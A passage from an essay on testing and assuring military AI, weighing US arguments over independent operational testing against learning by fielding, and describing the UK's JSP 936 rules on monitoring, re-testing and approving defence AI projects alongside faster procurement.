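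Schmidt and Guertin, the last two directors of the operational test office, reply that independent tests have repeatedly exposed critical flaws that demonstrations and contractors' reports missed. Less testing may slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. They favour more automated testing but warn against dismissing experienced testers before the automated tools work. They have an obvious attachment to their old office, but the Mark 14 torpedo's history supports their argument. The Navy did learn from fielding the torpedo, but it needed 21 months of war to fix its faults.

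The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly mistakes show up in the field and how much harm they do. A military can field a drone detector early if it runs beside lookouts, because a miss leaves troops little worse off than before and staged flights will reveal many of the misses. It should not field an interceptor early if the system might attack a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 flights, because the first few hundred flights would probably show no errors and the first error could kill a crew.

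Learning by fielding also requires keeping records. In a separate review of AI purchases, GAO recommended that the department require its officials to collect lessons from those purchases systematically. This recommendation and the three officials who did not know about monitoring suggest that the department has adopted faster fielding without yet ensuring that it learns from the results.

Independent testing can take place throughout development instead of in one long stage at the end. In an earlier review, GAO compared the Pentagon with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect user feedback throughout. The rules for most major weapons programmes largely lacked these practices. For the detector, independent testers could run a fixed set of flights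 on every software update and keep the slower trials for new conditions.

### The United Kingdom's JSP 936

British rules deal with transfer more directly. If testers demonstrate performance in anything other than the final operational system, JSP 936 says differences between the environments "must be analysed, understood and mitigated". A project has to define the environment in which the AI has performed acceptably, and monitor both that environment and the AI's performance. After an update, testers have to check old behaviour as well as new. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit has to stop using it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

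The directive covers all defence projects that include AI and, unlike the American manual, makes no exception for generative models. Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk. Projects with minor or moderate risk are approved within their own part of the ministry, those with major risk go to a defence-wide committee, and the most serious go to a top official or, exceptionally, to ministers. A project may argue that its AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces, so the comparison with lookouts is relevant here too.

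The rules are less demanding in practice than they sound. A cover note calls them an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development, and tells teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Each project decides what counts as an "appropriate rate" of monitoring. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook with templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limits. The handbook, which Whittaker summarises for suppliers in *AI and Defence*, treats assurance as a repeating cycle.

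Britain is also speeding up procurement. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI that opened in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken 6.5 years on average. But the monitoring duties in JSP 936 have not yet become concrete contract terms, so suppliers may not be obliged to provide the data that monitoring needs. The ministry has a pilot facility, the AI Model Arena, that tests models in realistic mission settings before purchase. CSIS proposes using the results as a baseline and requiring re-evaluation of any system that departs from them in service.
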